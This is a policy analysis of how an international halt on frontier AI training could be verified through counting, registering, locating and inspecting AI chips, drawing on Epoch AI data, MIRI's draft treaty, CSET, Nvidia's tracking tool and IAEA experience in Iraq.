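Epoch AI's sales data leave out some old and obscure chips. The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, and they exclude the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. The missing early years matter less because sales have grown so quickly. On the extrapolation above, chips from 2026 alone make up about three-fifths of the stock. But the old chips still work, and a university that bought a few dozen in 2021 may have passed them on to anyone.

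Epoch AI's totals include retired chips, which a worldwide count would have to subtract. An owner could hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Suppose most owners lose 3 percent of their chips, and one owner with a million chips reports losing 4 percent (these rates are invented). The extra 10,000 could be the result of bad luck or poor cooling, or they could be the start of a secret cluster. The simple remedy is to keep a failed chip in the owner's total until an inspector has seen it and watched someone destroy it. This won't work for chips that owners scrapped years ago, because inspectors can no longer examine them.

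### Who has to register

The verifier also has to decide how small a cluster of chips must be to be exempt. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Under the draft's definition, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if someone has networked them to work on a job together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains the choice of 25 gigabits. That speed is slower than the links inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center, so ordinary people shouldn't break the rule by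 accident.

The same article describes a loophole in which an evader could scatter thousands of chips among small sites, each below the limit, and train one model across all of them over the internet. The third test already forbids this, but if inspectors found one site, its owner could claim it was a small cluster working alone.

In April 2026 MIRI closed part of the gap by adding a limit on memory. A cluster now needs registration if it exceeds either the computing capacity of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. The memory limit is the stricter of the two for older chips, which have a lot of memory for their speed. The larger version of Nvidia's A100 has the same 80 gigabytes of memory as an H100 but about a third of its speed, so the new rule cuts the number an evader could put in one unregistered site from 50 to 16.

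MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and raises the number of sites needed fivefold, to tens of thousands. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to a scale nobody has tried. If they are roughly right, the evader would have to send technicians to all those sites and trust every technician to keep quiet.

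Smaller runs, however, could be split among unregistered clusters. The 290 H100s that could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would fit into 19 such clusters of 16, though slow connections would raise that number somewhat. The verifier therefore needs to estimate how many chips are in clusters too small to require registration, even though it will never inspect them. It could base this estimate on sales to small buyers.

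A higher threshold would make the count much easier, because a government wouldn't have to write to every university department with three servers. But it would also make evasion easier. Someone evading the count would have to spread 29,000 H100s across about 1,800 sites if the threshold were 16, but only about 60 if it were 500.

### How many missing chips are too many

To relate the completeness of the count to the significant hidden compute discussed earlier, we multiply the world stock by the share of chips the count misses and compare the result with the number of chips a forbidden run needs. The table shows this comparison for both the 20 million estimate and the extrapolated 50 million.

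| Share missed | Missing from 20 million | Missing from 50 million | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, from 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 86 |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 750,000 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 50,000 | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 5,000 | 0.17 |

The count would have to cover more than 99.94 percent of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents to leave fewer than 29,000 unaccounted for. If the halt lasted two years, 4,000 chips would be enough for the same run, and the count would have to cover 99.992 percent. A first count seems very unlikely to be that complete, since nobody can now account for the locations of smuggled chips to within a million. Forbidding only runs of 10²⁷ FLOP would lower the requirement to about 99.4 percent for a 100-day halt, which is still very demanding.

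A list of one developer's chips can be far less exact than a worldwide count. Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate. 29,000 H100-equivalents was 2.4 percent of that, but under 0.15 percent of the world stock on the same date. The worldwide count would have to be about 17 times as accurate, in percentage terms, while relying on owners who never agreed to anything and records in different languages and formats.

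The table overstates the risk by treating all the missing chips as if one evader held them. If a hundred unconnected owners each lost track of 5,000 chips, half a million chips would be missing, but none of the owners could finish the run in 100 days. A verifier would do better to limit the uncounted compute that any one government or company could bring together. By that measure, the smuggled chips are the worst case. They amount to 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 1.5 to 8 percent of the stock of 20 million, and most are in one country, whose government could gather them.

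Plan A is the scheme for the United States and China in *AI 2040*. A short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), reports that the plan involves tracking 98.5 percent of chips through audited sites. If that figure is a share of computing power, 1.5 percent would be untracked. If the total is 20 million H100-equivalents, the untracked share is 300,000, just enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. If the total is 50 million, the untracked share is 750,000, which could complete that run in about 39 days, or a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four.

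For a halt that begins soon after the count, 98.5 percent is therefore too low unless the missing chips are thinly spread. That figure makes more sense under the plan's timetable, in which AI grows rapidly under supervision in the early 2030s and pauses only in the middle of that decade. During the years of growth, a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would fall steadily behind the lawful ones. If all new chips went to audited sites, the project would also be left with aging hardware by the time the pause began. In a halt called in 2027, by contrast, the hidden chips would be as modern as the counted ones.

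## Keeping track of chips after they are counted

A count of chips starts going out of date the day it ends, because owners sell machines, technicians replace broken parts, and factories ship new chips. Someone may also be moving racks to a building unknown to inspectors. The verifier has to notice when a listed chip is moved and register each new chip before it can go missing.

### Seals, cameras and recounts

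The simplest methods need no new technology. Inspectors match each chip's serial number to a hall and a rack, then seal the rack with a tag that is hard to copy and breaks when someone opens the door. On the next visit, they compare the tag with a photograph taken during the previous visit. Cameras cover the doors and loading bays, which every departing machine has to pass. From there, they don't record anybody's screen. The IAEA uses seals and cameras at nuclear sites, where material may sit untouched for years.

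AI chips need more attention. If 5 percent of them fail each year (an invented rate), a hall of 10,000 loses about ten a week, and a technician has to break a seal to replace each one. The site could save its repairs for one day a week, when an inspector is there to put on new seals. Otherwise broken seals would become so common that the verifier could learn nothing from them.

Recounts can catch what the seals and cameras miss, using the same random sampling as the first count. If 1 percent of a site's chips have gone, the chance of finding every chip in a sample of *n* is about 0.99ⁿ. The inspector wants that chance to be 5 percent or less:

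*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298

The number of chips an inspector needs to check hardly depends on the size of the site. Detecting a 1 percent loss takes 258 checks at a site with 1,000 chips and 298 at a site with 100,000. The inspector should choose the sample on arrival, so that nobody can prepare for it.

A forbidden run needs a much smaller share of the world's chips than of one developer's, so a loss of 1 percent isn't always the right one to look for. The table shows how many chips must be sampled for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, treating every chip as one H100. It uses Developer A's corrected list and the extrapolated world stock.

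| Chips missing | Sample from A's 376,000 | Sample from 50 million worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 29,000 (a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days) | 38 | 5,200 |
| 6,000 (the cautious threshold for the same run) | 187 | 25,000 |
| 4,000 (the same run over two years) | 281 | 37,400 |

Even 37,400 checks would be feasible if the records were perfect. But suppose one listed chip in a thousand is in the wrong place because of a clerical error. In A's sample of 187, the inspectors would expect about three stolen chips and probably no errors. In the worldwide sample of 25,000, they would also expect about three stolen chips, along with about 25 errors. They could look for clusters, since errors should be scattered while a theft may come from a few sites. But an evader who knows this will take a few chips from many places.

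The time between recounts also has to be shorter than a training run. An evader who removes 29,000 chips the day after a quarterly recount has about 90 of the 100 days the run needs before the next recount. More frequent visits on random dates would keep the evader from relying on that much time.

Much of this could begin with existing equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) concluded, under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, that existing hardware is enough to verify some international AI agreements, while others need major investment in new infrastructure.

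### Asking a chip where it is

Location verification lets the verifier check a chip between visits without sending anybody. The most promising version measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds inside, and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
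3. The landmark checks the signature against the register, which shows that the answer came from that chip's key.
4. The landmark measures the time between question and answer.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

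If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometers. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip could still be across the border in Malaysia, and landmarks in other cities would help narrow down its location.

Cheating is hard because an owner can easily delay a chip's reply but would find it very hard to speed one up. Delaying the reply makes the chip look farther from the landmark, which only raises suspicion. However, radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light in fiber, so a government with a direct radio link could put a chip 50% farther away than the formula permits. A careful verifier should allow for this, and can do so by using 300 kilometers per millisecond in the formula, though the resulting limit is looser.

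*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared delay measurements with GPS. GPS is far more precise but easier to fake. IAPS thought that a software-only version of the delay method would be feasible and would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026, is more guarded. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, who worked on the report, told Tavenner that only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. GPS, video inspections, mailing chips in for inspection, inventory software and guessing a chip's location from the networks it connects to all fall short on security, and some have other faults.

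CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios under varying conditions, estimating how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET describes the cost of a ping system as "feasible but non-trivial", and sees the system's value in giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also warns that pings have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET would therefore keep inspections and use pings to decide where to send inspectors.

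One of these shortcomings is precision, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles is about a third of a millisecond of delay, and routers, bends in the cable and the time the chip takes to sign its answer all add more. Accuracy of 20 miles may be enough for export controls, where the aim is usually to tell one country from another. Verifying a halt requires knowing whether a chip is still in a monitored hall, and a ping can't distinguish that hall from a warehouse ten miles away. A ping also can't show who is using the chip or whether the chip is training anything.

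The secret key is another weak point, because someone who extracts it can put it in a small computer in the permitted building and have that computer answer while the chip works elsewhere. Relaying messages through a box near the landmark doesn't help a cheat who lacks the key, because the real chip still has to sign each answer and the round trip takes time. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest recognizing a chip by quirks of its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. They re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small tests.

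This matters more under a worldwide halt. Extracting keys from thousands of chips is probably beyond most smugglers, who want to resell their stock quickly. But a government hiding a cluster for a secret training run has laboratories, time and permanent physical access to the chips.

A chip that doesn't answer pings may be stolen, broken, unplugged or behind a faulty router. The verifier needs a rule for unanswered pings, such as inspecting any site where more than a set share of chips miss a week of them. Without such a rule, an evader can defeat the system by disconnecting the chips from the internet, which a secret cluster would probably do anyway.

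### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. At the time, installing it was optional, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Star. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

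Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. If each does 2.3 times the work of an H100, that is about 230,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 0.5 percent of a world stock of 50 million. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News reports that the signed self-reports the tool relies on work only on Nvidia's two newest families of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100s and H200s that make up much of the older stock belong to an earlier family. Chips by other designers, which Epoch AI estimates supply up to 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, would need their own tools.

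The results go to the cloud companies, which can show them to the Bureau of Industry and Security in an audit. A verifier would want the readings directly, from landmarks that neither the chip's owner nor its maker controls. CSET recommends something similar for export controls, where an independent body certified by the bureau would run the servers.

No US law yet requires any of this. The leading proposal, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to verify where the chips are. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply under the current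 draft: facility inspections, company statements, and pings.

In mid-November the act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defense bill. Pressure to act has grown since then. On December 3, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggled chips and the company's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

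Chip makers have objected on two grounds, the first being that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it but never put that in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. CSET's work suggests that both sides are partly right, because pings are feasible but nobody has run them at this scale against a determined opponent.

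The other objection is that a tracking feature could be used to spy on customers or shut off their chips. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. This addresses the concern about shutting off chips better than the concern about who sees their locations.

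China has raised the same fear about American chips. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. A news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) says the regulator cited American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and disabled remotely.

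A worldwide halt would require more from China than that, because a full set of ping records would show where its AI data centers are. China might accept landmarks that it runs jointly with the United States and that report only whether each chip is inside its permitted region. It would presumably also insist on the same checks for chips in the United States. Until the two countries agree on such a system, seals and recounts at declared sites are easier to ask for, because neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

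### New chips and dead ones

If chip production continues during a halt, the chips in the first count will soon provide only a minority of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the chips first counted would provide less than a third of capacity after one year and about 9 percent after two. Records of new production would then matter more than the first count.

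New chips come from the same few factories whose records the first count used. The best place to register a chip is probably the final test, after a packaging plant has joined the processor to its memory. Every chip goes through this test, and by then it is a finished product with its own serial number. An inspector could record the number, the model and the information needed to check the chip's signature. Chips that fail would go into a locked bin for destruction, because some may still work well enough to sell as slower models.

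Companies with sensitive products used to send employees to watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this expensive and open to abuse, and notes that it is hard to account for millions of chips at every stage. It is cheaper to seal the crates at the packaging plant, scan them at each handover, and keep every chip on the sender's account until the receiver confirms its arrival.

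CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC's production count could have been accurate without showing where those chips were going, so the register has to record, for each chip, a building where an inspector can see it.

Small losses also add up. If factories ship 4 million H100-equivalents a month and one in a thousand goes missing, 4,000 disappear each month. After a little over seven months, the missing chips could complete the run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

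Dead chips stay on the list, as before, until an inspector sees them destroyed. At the 3 percent failure rate assumed for the first count, about 11,000 chips on A's list would fail each year, and about 1.5 million worldwide. Inspectors can't make a separate trip for each one, so owners could keep dead chips in a sealed cage, and an inspector could scan and shred the whole batch every few months. A chip that goes back to its maker for repair needs an entry for the trip in each direction. Otherwise, owners could hide working chips by listing them as under repair.

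### Keeping a register for one company or for everyone

Under a single-developer halt, the verifier only needs to know about deliveries to the data centers that A uses, so it can ignore the factories. It can recount the chips at those data centers, which are limited in number.

But recounts miss the change most likely to matter. A rents most of its chips, so a cloud provider can give it 10,000 more in an afternoon without moving any machines or changing their serial numbers, seals or ping times. The verifier therefore has to keep its list current mainly from the providers' records of which customer has which machines, and use physical recounts as an occasional check that those machines exist.

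A worldwide register needs a report every time a chip changes owner or address, but it doesn't need to record which customer is using the chip at a given moment, as long as the chip stays in a monitored building. If one chip in twenty changes owner or address each year (another rate invented for illustration), the register has to process changes for 2.5 million H100-equivalents a year, on top of new production. Both the seller and the buyer should report each sale, so that if one of them doesn't, the records won't match.

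CSET would make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip's designer or an independent organization. In a worldwide halt, the designer may be the most practical choice to keep the day-to-day records, because it already knows the serial numbers, but the verifier would need its own copy. The verifier would also have to hear from owners who have nothing to do with frontier AI and little reason to remember the rule. For example, if a small cloud company went bankrupt and its creditors auctioned off the servers, the liquidator would have to know about the register.

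## Searching for undeclared sites as well as watching known ones

A register can track only the chips entered in it. Smuggled chips, or chips that an owner hid before the first count, may be running in a building the verifier doesn't know about. Someone has to search for such buildings, which is a very different job from watching the declared ones.

At a known site, inspectors have the address, the owner's agreement to let them in and the number of chips that should be there. Once they have checked the chips and the jobs, they are finished until the next visit. A search for undeclared sites has no such end, because the verifier doesn't know where a hidden site is, what it looks like or whether it exists, and finding nothing doesn't prove there isn't one.

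A search that finds nothing still makes a hidden site less likely. Suppose the verifier initially sees a 20 percent chance of a hidden site, and its search would find one half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11 percent. A second empty search lowers it to about 6 percent and a third to about 3 percent, but no number of searches lowers it to zero. These figures also assume that each search could find what the earlier ones missed, so they don't apply to repeated satellite surveys that would all miss the same underground hall.

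### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, the IAEA inspected the nuclear facilities Iraq had declared but did not search for others. Inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research center at Tuwaitha twice a year. Thorne (1992), a former IAEA official who led one of the later missions, wrote in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the declared facilities covered little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq ran part of its secret weapons program in buildings next to the inspected ones, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010). The inspection agreement essentially limited inspectors to certain points in declared facilities and gave them little information about anywhere else. The Washington Institute, a think tank, reports that the IAEA eventually found nuclear work at thirty Iraqi sites,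 only one of which Iraq had declared.

Inspectors also missed some activity at the sites they were watching. IAEA records show that Iraq secretly separated plutonium inside facilities under inspection, though only about six grams.

The hidden program came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council ordered inspections. The first team, in May 1991, located most of the declared nuclear material but could not prove that any secret work had taken place. It did find it odd that Tarmiya, a site where Iraq said it made transformers, had needed a huge supply of electricity and was full of identical distribution cabinets. Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium.

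The second team asked to enter the military camp where the equipment had gone. Iraq refused for three days, and by then the equipment had disappeared. The team gave no warning of where it would go next. Guards again refused entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. Iraq declared its enrichment program within days.

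The IAEA's board approved a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A country that chooses to add this protocol to its existing inspection agreement has to report on much more of its nuclear industry and open every building on a declared site. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the IAEA can also request access to any other location it specifies, with at least 24 hours' notice. At declared sites, two hours' notice can be enough. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) says inspectors can also take environmental samples beyond the declared locations, although sampling across a wide area needs the board's approval.

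Rosenthal and colleagues think the IAEA can now draw meaningful conclusions about the absence of secret nuclear work in countries that apply the protocol. But joining is voluntary, and by March 2023 the protocol was in force in 141 states, according to the IAEA.

### What carries over to chips

A treaty on AI chips could copy several of these rules. Inspectors need access to the whole site. If they may enter only the halls an owner has listed, they could repeat the mistake at Tuwaitha and miss a secret cluster next door that uses the same power supply and security gate. In 1992 the IAEA also changed when and how countries report the designs of new facilities, to learn of them earlier. If owners had to report every large data center before building it, an unreported one would be suspicious as soon as satellite images showed its foundations.

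Inspectors looking for undeclared AI training have no equivalent of the environmental sampling used in nuclear inspections. Uranium work leaves tiny particles that can be found long after the equipment has gone. If a hall held 29,000 chips last week and they have since been moved, inspectors may find only empty racks and far more cooling equipment than a warehouse needs. Undeclared sites are also hard to distinguish from the many innocent data centers, whose owners often keep their tenants' names confidential.

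Inspectors could probably give 24 hours' notice and still find the chips. At eight to a server, 29,000 H100s fill about 3,600 servers, which would be hard to truck away overnight without anyone noticing. The operator could erase the training run much faster. Under a worldwide halt, that erasure may not matter, because a large undeclared cluster is a breach whatever it has been running. Under a single-developer halt, the same cluster could legally belong to B, and inspectors would have to prove that A was using it.

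Inspectors in Iraq also had leverage because the country had just lost a war and the Security Council was threatening stronger sanctions. Inspectors looking for a secret cluster in the United States or China would have much less leverage if they were refused entry.

### Looking from above

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compiled an early catalog of ten ways to detect forbidden training or data centers. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite and aerial sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The other two, location tracking and automatic reporting of misuse, depend on features of the chips. Wasil and colleagues list at least one way to evade each method, and they argue for combining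 the methods because each covers some of the others' weaknesses.

Since then, satellite imagery has had an extensive public trial. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 sites, all in the United States. By September 2026, the database had grown to 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an estimate of 46 percent for December 3, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent.

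Epoch AI's analysts look for three things that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the building can shed, and from that its power capacity. They then guess the chip model to estimate computing capacity. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but larger mistakes happen. When the analysts misidentified the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which they recognized as unrealistic for its size.

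The method also works in countries that publish little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Chinese site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment, based on images, company disclosures and what is known about Huawei's chips.

But Horinger was already publicly known. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, news story or social media post before searching for it. For example, its analysts read in a news story that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognized the shape of the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. Without the news story, they'd have had no reason to look there. They sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

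The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction at a known address but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Images of known sites have revealed discrepancies. In April 2025 a developer in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures of a new data center were complete, but images from earlier that month showed that the foundations weren't finished. Aerial photographs of xAI's site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, though the company had been offered permits for 15.

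Epoch AI's database misses over half of the world's AI compute. Governments verifying a halt could probably find more, because Epoch AI is a small group that prioritizes the largest sites, and governments have better satellites. But hardly any of the owners it missed were trying to hide their sites, and hidden sites would be harder to find.

The sites that matter for a halt can also be quite small. A cluster of 29,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days and would need about 41 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per H100. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing from its data. Some buildings also show little from the outside, whatever their size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips.

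Infrared images, which show heat, may help with those buildings. Wasil and colleagues thought them particularly promising because the heat from so many chips is hard to mask, but noted that an evader could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for further research. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish the heat of objects 3.5 meters across, which should be enough to pick out parts of a building.

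Searching everywhere is expensive. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one pass over 9.6 million square kilometers, roughly the area of China, would cost about $144 million at the lowest price. Images sharp enough to count cooling fans would cost more, and clouds would spoil some images. A verifier would do better to begin with places that have enough electricity for AI training.

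### Electricity, permits and purchases

Electricity use was the first clue at Tarmiya, and it may be the best place to start when searching for undeclared chips. A site that uses 41 megawatts day and night stands out among ordinary commercial buildings. If grid companies cooperate, the verifier can ask for a list of all large customers and compare each one's consumption with its stated business. Otherwise, the verifier has to rely on intelligence or on measurements taken elsewhere on the grid.

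The comparison doesn't work as well for sites where heavy electricity use is normal. Wasil and colleagues mention that an evader could put a data center inside a power plant, where some of the electricity might never pass through a customer's meter. A smelter or chemical works might also hide one. The verifier would have to check whether the factory's output accounted for its electricity use.

Building a data center also creates paperwork. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application often gives their number and size. Some applications include the site plan and the owner's name, and building and water permits may add more detail. These records are useful for catching a company that is hiding something from its own government, but a government that is hiding a site can keep them out of the public files.

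Purchases are harder to control from one office, because a data center needs far more than chips. Baker and colleagues suggest checking with the companies that supply its specialized parts. A maker of large cooling units, for example, would know if it had delivered forty to an ordinary warehouse. Banks can report unusual payments, as they already do for suspected money laundering, and customs offices can look for imports that no declared site explains. An evader can use shell companies and domestically made equipment to avoid these checks. Iraq's purchasing network was large and well funded, and inspectors pieced it together only after the war.

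### People who know

Secret sites need staff, and some staff may disclose what they know. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers.

If each person on a secret project independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it (an invented figure), a project with 287 people would have a 94 percent chance of at least one report, and one with 30 people would have a 26 percent chance. An evader would therefore keep the team small and choose people who were loyal or afraid, though someone would still have to install the machines even if AI did most of the research.

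A whistleblower program tries to make each person more likely to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch together received $83 million. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reporting chip export violations. A halt would need a program that also covered forbidden training.

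Money is little use to an employee who can't contact the verifier safely. Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers meet employees in person at regular intervals, so that a meeting doesn't single anyone out, and that employees be allowed to read some of their employer's declarations confidentially. A technician who has just installed a thousand servers might not know that they're illegal, but would notice that they were missing from the declaration. Verifiers can also use the meetings to interview employees, since people who are covering something up may contradict one another.

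Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into computers and recruit sources without the suspected party's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies. But an agency may not be willing to show how it knows, so other countries have to decide whether to trust an accusation from a rival, or from an ally with its own reasons for making it. The usual solution is to use the tip to choose where to inspect, since inspectors can show everyone what they find.

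### Challenge inspections

The treaty banning chemical weapons allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites that the inspected party hasn't declared. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which isn't yet in force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers after a suspicious event.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China could order inspections at random or on suspicion. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), also from MIRI, cites the 18 inspections a year that the New START nuclear treaty allowed the United States and Russia. Those inspections show that rivals will admit each other's inspectors to sensitive places. But they were mostly structured counts of weapons at declared bases, so they're a better precedent for watching known sites than for searching for undeclared ones.

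The main weakness of a challenge inspection is that somebody has to know where to go. Baker and colleagues therefore class such inspections, like satellite images, as a supplement to stronger methods. They doubt that either would find a well-hidden site, especially an underwater one. But hiding a site that well can also expose it, because few companies know how to build data centers underwater, and any of their employees could report the job.

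Instead of inspecting immediately on a weak lead, the verifier could first ask the owner for an explanation, then open a focused investigation, and later demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the chips. But each step gives an evader time to clear the building, which took Iraq only three days. A treaty should therefore set a deadline for letting inspectors in and allow them to watch every exit while they wait. It could also treat a refusal as a breach in itself, to discourage stalling.

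### Training spread over many small sites

Spreading training over many small sites makes it harder to detect by size and power use, because no single site has to stand out. Sites below the registration threshold wouldn't be on the verifier's list either. Rahman assessed six responses for how well each would work against a private group and against a government, and how much it would burden everyone else.

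| Response | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
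| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These grades are one researcher's judgment, not test results. They are based mostly on the reasoning that a scattered operation has to buy more hardware and involve more people, which makes it easier to detect through chip registers, financial investigations and whistleblowers. Internet traffic reveals little because nearly all of it is encrypted. Capping connection speeds might work if anyone could impose the caps, but this would also slow the internet for ordinary households, and there are too many connections to audit.

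Inspections can be more useful here than their "medium" rating suggests, because evidence found at one small site may lead inspectors to the others. Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since a training run can continue after losing a few of them. A MIRI article from April called it "highly unlikely" that a scattered operation could stay secret under MIRI's draft agreement. Rahman is more cautious about governments, and accepts that none of these tools alone would defeat a determined government.

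### Dividing the inspectors' time

However good its methods are, the verifier has a limited number of inspectors to divide between watching known sites and searching for undeclared ones. Suppose it has 600 inspector-days (one inspector working for one day) to use during a forbidden training run. The numbers in this example are invented.

There are 60 known sites. A proper visit to one takes ten inspector-days and has a 90 percent chance of exposing a forbidden training run there. The run could instead be hidden in one of 20,000 buildings with enough power. Checking one of these buildings takes only two inspector-days, because thousands of chips are hard to miss once an inspector is inside.

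If the verifier spends all its time on known sites, it has a 90 percent chance of catching a breach at one of them and no chance of catching one at a hidden site. If it spends all its time searching blindly, it can check 300 buildings, which gives it a 1.5 percent chance of finding the hidden site. For the same amount of time, watching known sites is therefore 60 times as likely to catch a breach there as searching is to find the hidden site. But the evader can choose where to train, and would choose the hidden site.

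Now suppose the verifier has three weak signals for every building: unexplained electricity use, heat in an infrared image, and purchases of cooling equipment. Each flags the hidden site 60 percent of the time and an honest building 5 percent of the time, and they are independent of one another. Any one of them alone would flag about 1,000 honest buildings. The chance that at least two flag the hidden site is:

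3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ ≈ 65 percent

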